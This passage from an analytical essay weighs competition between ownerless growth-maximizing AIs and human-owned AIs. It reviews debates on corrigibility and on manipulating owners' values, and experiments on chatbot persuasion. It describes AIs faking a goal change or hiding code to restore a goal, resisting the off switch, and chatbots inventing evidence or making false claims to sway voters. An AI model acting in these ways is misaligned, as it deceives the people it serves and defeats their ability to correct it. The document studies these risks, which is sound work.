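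A competitor could introduce the error deliberately. Manheim cited experiments in which attackers made a classifier much less accurate by changing a limited number of labels in its training data. Choosing a successor's goal would be much harder than reducing accuracy, but a competitor who managed it could gain all the firm's resources and a capable ally. The firm's AI could avoid the risk by making only exact copies of itself, but it would then improve more slowly.

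### Which rivals have a goal beyond persuasion

The pension fund's AI shares most of these weaknesses, since it also relies on evidence, records and successors, so the asymmetry concerns only the goal. People can persuade a human owner or amend an institution's charter, so only the ownerless system could have a goal that persuasion can't change. It would also have to defend that goal and control its own code.

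### Misleading and recruiting

Misleading an agent means giving it false beliefs so that it pursues its own goal badly, while recruiting it means changing its goal so that its resources serve someone else's. If the fund tricks the firm's AI into buying worthless fields, the firm loses money but remains a competitor. If the firm converts the fund's trustees, it gains the teachers' savings and perhaps the trustees' help in converting others.

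Suppose the world has 1,000 units of resources, and the owners of 10 units go over to the maximizers. The human side could try to restore the previous ratio between the two sides by tricking maximizers into wasting resources.

| Maximizers' holdings before the conversion | Units they must waste to restore the ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11 |
| 500 | 20 |
| 900 | 100 |

If maximizers start with a share m of the world's resources, it takes 1/(1 − m) wasted units to offset each converted unit. That ratio is close to one while m is small, but it grows so large once maximizers hold most of the world's resources that deception becomes a poor answer to conversion. Waste also leaves less for people to use later, even if they win.

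Some deceptions transfer resources to the deceiver. Pascal's mugger keeps the victim's wallet, and a trader who posts fake orders can profit from how other traders react. But a swindler gains only what the victim hands over, while someone who converts the victim to their cause may also gain contributions from the victim's future income.

Deception is also less durable than conversion. A maximizer that discovers it has bought the wrong land will try to correct the mistake, because doing so serves its goal. A converted trustee judges by the new values and may see nothing to correct. But one well-timed trick could still be decisive. If the firm's AI wrongly trusted a hosting company that was about to switch it off, for instance, rivals could defeat it without recruiting it.

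Rivals may also be able to recruit a maximizer by bargaining with it. Omohundro thought that a very poor system might accept payment to add a marketer's products to its goals, and that a defeated one would rather give up part of its goal than be destroyed. According to Miller and colleagues, a rational AI should change its goal if it expects the change to serve its current goal better. This usually requires other agents that can harm or help it and can at least partly observe its goal. A human-centered coalition could therefore threaten to switch off the firm's AI unless it gives weight to the teachers' pensions.

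Such a bargain could change the AI's goal more than the AI intended. Miller and colleagues described a paperclip maximizer that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximizer, after which both value the two products equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because they now care enough about thumbtacks to accept a world without paperclips. The paperclip maximizer has consented to both changes and ends up opposed to its original goal.

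The coalition would have to verify that the firm's AI had really changed its goal. The AI would serve its old goal better by only pretending to change, or by hiding a program that later restored that goal. It would also be willing to bargain only while it was weak enough to need the coalition's goodwill. Miller and colleagues expected that an AI would keep its original goal if it quickly became the most powerful agent in its surroundings.

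## Which wishes an obedient AI should follow when its owner's mind has been changed

A growth maximizer that defends its goal treats any attempt to change that goal as an attack. The pension fund's AI can't treat every change in what its trustees want that way, because they may have good reasons to change their minds. Suppose the investment firm flatters and misleads the trustees for a year, until they sincerely want to move half of the teachers' savings into the firm. An intent-aligned AI will try to move the money as they ask.

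Instead of the trustees' current wishes, the AI could follow what they wanted before the campaign began, what they will think once the deal is done, or their preferences on reflection, meaning what they would want after careful and well-informed thought. These usually agree closely enough that designers can ignore the choice, but manipulation makes them diverge. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a definition of alignment based on satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

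### Whether an AI should respect its owner's mistakes

Wei Dai and Christiano argued about this in the comments under Christiano's 2019 post on strategy-stealing. Dai pointed out that people plan badly compared with an ideal strategist who shares their goals. Designers may want an AI to respect its owner's mistakes so that it stays corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Dai thought such an AI would do much worse than one that understood its owner's real goals and pursued them with all its ability, especially if unaligned AIs could exploit the owner's errors.

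Christiano replied that he had broader wishes in mind than Dai supposed. He meant an owner who asks the AI to make money and keep the owner in control of it, or better still to acquire flexible influence. Such an owner leaves the AI to work out which resources will matter, instead of saying "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable".

He added that the AI should follow these wishes as they would be on reflection. Owners often can't tell whether they still control a complicated situation, so an AI that relied on their present opinion might leave them feeling in control after they had lost it. The trustees presumably want to stay in charge of the teachers' savings. If they would realize on reflection that the transfer puts the firm in charge, the fund's AI has a reason to object to their order.

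Dai was not satisfied. Christiano's earlier writing had described AI systems that learn narrow aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected him of using a narrow sense of "short-term preferences" to argue that his approach was safe and a broad sense to argue that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow learners were components for use in training, and that the finished AI would be more capable.

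Dai also asked what would happen to the off switch. Corrigibility was originally meant to let someone stop the AI by pressing a button. An AI that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would on reflection want it to keep running might resist when the owner tries to press it. Christiano agreed that following preferences on reflection was not the same as being corrigible, and said designers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway for robustness. But if the trustees can always overrule the AI, the firm can still get the savings by manipulating them, and if they can't, nobody can stop an AI that has misjudged what they would want.

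Christiano argued that an AI that understood these arguments should do at least as well as it would by copying its rivals. If the owner expects the resources other agents are gathering to prove more useful, the AI serves the owner better by gathering them too. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A player may know that the opponent is taking better positions and still be unable to respond without letting an AI that plays to win choose every move.

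The exchange ended without agreement. Christiano thought an idealized process of reflection was the best available way to define what someone really wants, but he accepted that any particular process could fail. Neither had a procedure that the fund's AI could run.

### How a faithful AI can corrupt its owner's values

An owner's values can also go wrong when no rival is involved. In 2018 Dai compared people with machine-learning systems, which often make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. Attackers can exploit this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. He came to believe that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and that it is hard to say where that region ends.

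A well-meaning AI could take its owner out of that region by giving them power faster than their moral judgment can develop, or by inventing pleasures more addictive than today's video games. If the trustees asked what the fund should do with a sudden fortune, their AI might search millions of proposals for the one they would like best. Some would score highly because they were good, and others because they exploited a weakness in the trustees' judgment. Dai warned that such a search could amount to looking for adversarial examples, and that an AI trying to help could produce moral arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong.

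A commenter objected that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can err in the same direction. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting such weaknesses in others, and expected the check to fail more often against stronger optimization.

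Estimates of how much this matters are guesses. In a later debate with Dai, another researcher put the chance that AI persuasion causes an existential catastrophe at roughly 1 in 1,000, about a hundredth of his figure for misaligned AI. He reasoned that such a catastrophe would require people to choose to use AI this way, attack to be easier than defence, and the damage to be enormous. Dai thought misalignment was only one to five times as likely to be a problem on that scale. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, from November 2025, still lists human-AI safety among the problems that others need to understand better.

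### Good counsel and manipulation

The fund's AI could try to ignore only the changes of mind that manipulation caused, but it would need a way to tell manipulation from good advice. Dai observed in 2018 that this gives the attacker an advantage, because someone training an AI to manipulate can check whether the target has adopted the intended values, while someone training an AI to defend has no comparable test. Dai later suggested in *Wei Dai's shortform* that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well.

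The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that there is a principled line between counsel and manipulation, at least one that AI designers could use. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he traces the idea of manipulation to an intuition about free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people feel that the act came from Bob's will. The intuition treats a will as uncaused, but everyone's desires have causes, including biology and circumstances. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to understand those causes and find the intuition less and less useful. He also notes that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

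Byrnes found problems with each available definition. One compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. But a true fact can change someone's plans, so this test could penalize the fund's AI for telling the trustees that the firm's accounts are forged. Another requires the AI not to care what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes thought this matched ordinary intuitions well, but he doubted that an AI could explain anything new and difficult without caring whether the listener understood it. Since beliefs affect desires, an AI that cares what the listener understands also cares, in part, what the listener will want.

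A third definition would count influence as good if it moved people towards what they would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thought. This resembles Christiano's answer to Dai. Byrnes thought the idea worth pursuing, but asked whether such reflection has a definite result and whether a person would stay sane through it. He also knew of no way to train the brain-like AI he studies to have this aim. Designers could instead have the AI learn from people's judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. But an AI with another goal might then shift those judgments gradually, without ever violating the norms people held at the time.

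The researcher John Wentworth disagreed in a comment. He argued that a general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones and giving each to a different part of itself. If those parts kept overwriting one another's goals to get their own work done, the whole system would think badly. He concluded that any strong general intelligence must have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another, and he guessed that many systems would arrive at the same natural solution. Byrnes replied that people mostly avoid the problem by keeping the larger goal in the back of their minds, but Wentworth answered that people lose track of it all the time.

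Wentworth called his own argument frustratingly non-constructive, since it suggests that a solution exists without identifying it. The argument may also apply poorly to rivals, because the parts of one mind all suffer when they sabotage each other, while the investment firm profits from the trustees' mistakes.

Some cases are clear even if Byrnes is right. Forged accounts and invented deadlines are manipulation under the DeepMind definition, and a regulator could prohibit them without settling the nature of free will. Byrnes is concerned about an AI that has a strong aim of its own and looks for methods the definition doesn't cover. A definition that works for judging a salesman's conduct might fail as the only restraint on such an AI.

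### Which version of the owner should judge

Even an AI that knew exactly how a person's preferences change would still have to choose which preferences to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed this by extending the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. The standard model has states, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function that scores what happens. In the extended version, the reward function depends on a variable θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. The same event may therefore get a different score under a different θ, and the mathematics does not determine which θ to use.

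Their main example has one user, Bob, and an AI that recommends content. In each round the AI either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which leaves him a sceptic or turns him back into one. Bob scores a round of conspiracy theories at −100 when he is a sceptic and +100 when he is a believer. If doing nothing counts as 0, the totals for three rounds of conspiracy theories are as follows.

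| Whose preferences count | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the beginning | −300, so the AI does nothing | +300, so it shows them |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so it shows them | +300, so it shows them |
| Bob at the end | +300, so it shows them | +300, so it shows them |

Following Bob's present preferences gives the AI a reason to accept one bad round in exchange for making him easier to please later. Following his final preferences is worse, because it justifies converting him even over a single round. Following his initial preferences protects him only if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the AI keeps him one and would convert him again if he recovered, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. The trustees would be in the same position if the firm had changed their minds before their AI learned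 what they wanted.

Following an owner's initial preferences can also make him unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is now constantly unhappy.

In Bob's case the AI itself causes the change, so an obedient system can add to the danger from rivals. Carroll and colleagues studied simple cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. They proved that an AI that maximizes moment-by-moment reward will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it. Planning over shorter periods doesn't reliably prevent this. An AI that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait,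 which pleases users at first but later destroys their trust.

The paper compares eight rules and finds a fault in each. One rule is to follow a single privileged set of preferences, such as those a person would have after ideal reflection. This is formally close to Christiano's proposal, and someone still has to decide which preferences deserve to be privileged. They can't decide from Bob's numbers, because the numbers would be the same if the AI were offering piano lessons that he resented at first and later loved.

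Another rule is to follow the preferences a person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. It was meant to avoid lock-in, but it works badly for the pension fund. If the fund's AI does nothing, the firm continues its campaign, so under this rule the AI would follow preferences shaped by the firm's manipulation.

The most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction. The rule would stop the transfer of the teachers' savings, because the trustees would have objected before the campaign. It would also stop any sound investment that even one possible version of the trustees disliked. Like cutting off outside contact, the rule could cost the fund more in lost growth than it saved.

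These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. The rules can fail even though the analysis assumes that the AI knows all the person's possible preferences, so better information alone would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues were still cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count, and an AI might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

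### The costs of freezing an owner's wishes

The trustees could try to avoid this problem by writing down what they want today and instructing the AI never to accept changes. This would turn their goal by reference into a fixed goal, so the firm would gain nothing by persuading them afterwards. If every member of the human-centered coalition did this, a rival could gain on them only by growing faster.

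However, rivals would have a very strong reason to influence what people write on the day they record their wishes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that third parties can manipulate values recorded as free text. People asked for their values often answer with political slogans, which may express group loyalty or stand for a complicated position that the text does not explain. Lobbyists can also campaign over the wording. A rival that influenced the trustees' final document would not have to keep them persuaded, because the AI would enforce the result. Anyone who already sided with the rival could freeze their wishes too, and the coalition would have no way to win them back.

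Freezing the record also preserves honest mistakes. Carroll and colleagues imagined a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the record from time to time may not help, because people may repeat their old answers if the AI has kept them in the same frame of mind.

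The written words can also stop fitting the world. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will misfit situations that the AI's own activity creates. For example, what counts as fair in a market may change when AI systems trade there. New data on people's preferences won't solve this if people still express them in the old terms. The trustees might tell their AI to buy only assets they had listed as "safe", then find that widespread trading by similar systems had made those assets dangerous. With a fixed goal, the coalition would thus share some of the growth maximizer's weaknesses, including the risk that its goal loses its meaning.

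Nora Ammann, who studies how values change, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. She has described how written criteria can gradually narrow what people notice. A manager who reads job applications may discover an unexpected quality in a candidate and revise the job description. An AI that scores applications against the existing criteria will apply them better than the manager but, by default, will be worse at finding out that they are incomplete. Trustees who left every decision to a fixed document could similarly miss chances to learn what they care about.

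One reader of Ammann's work objected that people's deepest values are the ones they don't want to change, and that what look like changes in these values are only changes in how people pursue them. On this view, people could safely lock in their deepest values, including values about how their other preferences should change. But the reader conceded that people are confused about which of their values are deepest. The trustees might lock in a passing opinion because they mistook it for a fundamental value.

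People might also freeze their values for reasons unrelated to defence. Dai expected some to ask their AI to help prove their loyalty to a cause, and others to copy them for fear of losing status. The researcher who debated the risk of persuasion with him thought few people would go that far, partly because those who compete for status need to keep up with changing fashions.

The trustees could instead fix the procedure for changing their wishes and leave the wishes open. The AI would accept a new instruction only if it had come about in the right way. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when people's moral judgments shift over time, whether an AI should follow the shift depends on its cause, for instance on whether the later judgments reflect well-formed preferences or a failure to consider all the information. An AI that had to identify the cause would again need to distinguish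 counsel from manipulation. Simpler procedures, such as a waiting period or a second person's approval, do not require this because they apply to every change of mind, good or bad.

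## Controlled experiments on how far AI can move people

A waiting period or a second signature is worth adding only if outsiders can change what owners want. Researchers have tested a narrower version of that claim, usually in the same way. A participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats by text with an AI that argues for one side, and rates the statement again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat about something unrelated. The effect of the persuasion, in points, is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

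Early results gave little cause for alarm. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 review by Huang and Wang that combined 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was about as good as humans at changing people's attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing their intentions. AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

### Voters in three countries

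In 2025 David Rand and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American part, in which 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two. The researchers had told the chatbot to be polite and factual and to acknowledge the other person's views, and the participants knew it would try to persuade them.

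Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, while likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift is about four times the effect of political advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes the larger shift to Harris voters, but Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, agree with Waldron.

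The effect was much larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. Americans had probably settled their views of Trump long before, which would fit Science News' suggestion that chatbots matter most where people are undecided. The American conversations lasted about six minutes and seldom changed how people planned to vote. A month later, the effect had weakened but persisted.

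The chatbots persuaded people mostly by offering evidence, and were far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Some of the evidence was inaccurate, and in all three countries the chatbots made more false claims when they argued for candidates on the right.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

The investment firm in the pension fund example could always have hired good salespeople. AI makes the trustees' position worse only if it persuades better than those salespeople, costs less or reaches more people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuades better, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of the persuasion.

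The first three experiments used ten British policy questions. Participants talked to an AI or a human persuader without being told which, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, to concentrate on giving information. They also went to some trouble to find good human opponents:

- **Laypeople.** One group was a random sample of online workers. Another came from the top tenth or so of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
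- **Elite debaters.** All had reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions by vote and did about eight hours of paid research.
- **Professional canvassers.** They worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The best persuaders in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

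| Human persuaders | How many | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The gap narrowed slightly more than the table shows, because AI's lead of 4.6 over the uncoached debaters is pooled from three experiments. In the first experiment alone, the lead was 6.0.

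Even the best individual human persuader had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

### Writing speed and volume

An AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It had no measurable lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.7).

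The number of checkable claims in a conversation seems to explain most of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any difference between AI and humans. The restriction also lowered people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered ratings for enjoyment or feeling understood.

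This explanation has gaps. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Nobody assigned the number of claims at random either. More claims might work because each adds a little, because one of them suits the listener, or because a long list looks impressive. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, so a salesperson with prepared answers might do better.

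An earlier experiment on almost 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in 2025, suggested that AI persuades people mainly by giving them information. According to Science News, models simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points, while models told to supply many facts moved them by almost 11. The extra facts were often wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from roughly 80% to 60% when it was told to concentrate on facts.

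Hackenburg and colleagues found that readers rarely noticed such errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

Speed and volume don't favour any particular values. The pension fund's AI can write as fast as the investment firm's, so each side can use this advantage against the other if the trustees and the firm's owner are both open to persuasion. In the model of persuasion and growth, this would raise both conversion rates, a for the maximizers and b for the human side. If the rival had no owner and a fixed goal, only a would rise. The companies that build the AI models have a further advantage because they can decide which positions their systems will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues thought this could concentrate influence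 even if everyone had equal access.

### From opinions to small sums of money

The firm gains nothing from changing a trustee's opinion until the trustee acts on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some had first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. A third group had chatted about something unrelated.

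Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more. But nobody could lose more than £1, and many people will give away small change for a good cause without caring much about it. The experiment shows that AI can affect a real choice about money, but it is weak evidence of what would happen with savings.

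Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, used a larger sum and found no effect. Their 572 participants included people who decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed the choice with ChatGPT gave the charity £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. These differences are small enough to be chance, though the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

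People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so trusting an adviser evidently doesn't mean following their advice. The AI had no instructions to persuade anyone, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Asked directly how it would split the money, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested donating an average of only about £37, almost the same as the human advisers.

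An agreeable AI may therefore have little effect on its owner's choices, while the same system could change them if someone told it to. But the two donation experiments also differed in the amount of money, the charity and whether the money was certain, so the instruction to persuade is only one possible reason for the different results.

### Manipulative methods and their success

The AI systems Hackenburg tested persuaded people mainly by supplying claims. Akbulut and colleagues, who distinguish manipulation from other persuasion, tested whether methods that bypass people's reasoning made Google's Gemini 3 Pro better at influencing them. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health.

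The finance study came closest to the trustees' situation. Participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between two fictitious funds, one steady and one risky. They then discussed the choice with an AI that secretly favoured one fund, and divided the money again. In the policy study, the AI argued for or against a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition, and in the health study, it promoted one of two made-up supplements.

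The researchers instructed one version of the AI to use specific manipulative methods. A second version had the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. Other participants talked to no AI and instead read cards that also favoured one side. The percentages below come from Akbulut and colleagues' counts. The rows about switching include only people who started on the other side.

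| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI with a hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: gave bonus money to a campaign | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
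| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

AI had its largest effect on financial beliefs, which is bad news for the trustees, although most participants presumably knew less about investing than a trustee should. Behaviour changed less than belief, and the differences in campaign donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance. The investment result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Participants put the bonus, worth about a dollar, into whatever mix of funds they had finally chosen, so someone who rejected the AI's advice but felt confident afterwards would count as a success.

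The cards were one-sided too, so the table compares talking to an AI with reading cards. It may understate the AI's effect compared with no persuasion. In the health study, the cards were written as customer reviews and worked unusually well. Participants in that study also found the AI repetitive and less helpful than in the other studies.

Akbulut and colleagues then looked for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. The AI told to manipulate used at least one in 30.3% of its replies, and the other AI in 8.8%. Yet the two were about equally successful on policy.

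One likely reason is that a simple count adds together cues that work in different directions. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't prove that guilt backfires, since the AI may have used it when someone was already resisting. Both versions could also use ordinary arguments, and most of the manipulative version's replies did so without any of the eight cues.

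The count is also uncertain because another AI model identified the cues. That model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. Manipulation may also matter more in other settings. In the health study, the AI instructed to manipulate changed more minds than the one that wasn't, though nobody counted its cues.

Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act in the policy and health studies, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A firm that wanted money would care more about that willingness than about the beliefs.

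### Whether truth has a natural advantage

If true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, people could rely on open debate to expose a manipulative rival. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true claims have this advantage in a study of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. Starting with unsure people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false.

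In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safety training raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o complied just as readily and had similar effects. On average, then, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive than arguing against it.

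The averages don't show that large shifts were more common when the AI argued against a theory. In that case 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against one persuaded fewer people but led them to abandon it more fully.

Correction also worked. After the AI argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and in a second conversation it rebutted its own false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. This correction was close to ideal because it came immediately and from the same source as the deception. A trustee may never learn which of the firm's claims were false, and the firm is unlikely to tell them.

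In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. The increase was smaller partly because in 15% of conversations the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, it raised belief about a third less than the ordinary model did.

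The remaining effect came largely from true statements that gave a false impression. An AI can mention a real government secret, leave out the context, and let the reader conclude that another secret must exist. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this. The instruction to be truthful also safeguards people only if whoever controls the AI chooses to give it.

A fourth experiment gave newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but most of the models tested did not.

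The same experiment asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. The results favoured the truth much more than the private ratings did. After the AI had argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguing for a theory had much smaller effects, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately suspect. If that is generally true, false beliefs would spread less easily between people than the private ratings suggest.

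None of this shows how easily someone could change the trustees' values. Evidence can refute a false claim such as "the government controls the weather", but "the fund should be as large as possible" is an aim, so a fact-checker could not mark it as wrong. Any advantage that truth has would therefore help much less against a firm that openly promotes growth for its own sake than against one that lies about its returns.

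### Whether growth-centered values spread more easily

Christiano worried about asymmetric persuasion, where some values are easier to spread than others. None of these experiments tested how easily growth-centered values spread compared with others. The closest evidence comes from two smaller studies.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where a partner did not want to live. Before advising on one dilemma, three quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

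Afterwards, participants answered a standard questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had only read the text. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect, and came mainly from self-enhancement values, which include achievement and power. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

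All three chatbots moved people in the same direction without anyone intending it, so talking with AI might by default push people slightly towards values that suit a growth maximizer. But wanting to get ahead in one's own career is very different from wanting an investment firm to own everything. No chatbot in the experiment argued for growth or for caring about others, so the results can't show which argument would have persuaded more people.

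In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. If someone's rating was above the midpoint, a chatbot tried to make them more lenient, and if it was below, stricter. Ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Views about how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently.

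These results do not show that strict morals spread more easily than lenient ones. The chatbot argued for strictness only with people who started out lenient, and the comparison included only 26 participants. Both shifts were also towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, although Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation. And a person who judges one case of favouritism less harshly may not have changed their values.

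A better test could borrow Costello's design. Researchers would find people who were undecided about whether a pension fund should aim to grow as large as possible or to balance the claims of older and younger teachers. Equally capable AI systems would argue for one aim or the other, with the same time and access to facts. The researchers would then compare how many people each side won over, how many it kept after a year, and how easily the other side could change their minds.

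### From one conversation to control of an owner's resources

Nearly all these experiments measured opinions just after one paid conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more when they received a new £1.

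A lasting effect of 1.9 points from a 14-minute conversation is still impressive. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or they might not, since people may tire of the subject or hear the other side in between. The main experiments also gave each participant only one persuader at a time. If both sides had capable systems, the fund's AI and the firm's AI would probably argue in front of the same trustee, and these experiments did not test that situation.

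The participants had also agreed to talk. Outside a laboratory, a persuader's influence depends on what share of the population has such a conversation and whether people pay attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that covert persuasion in everyday use shifted views about a tenth as much as a single open conversation did.

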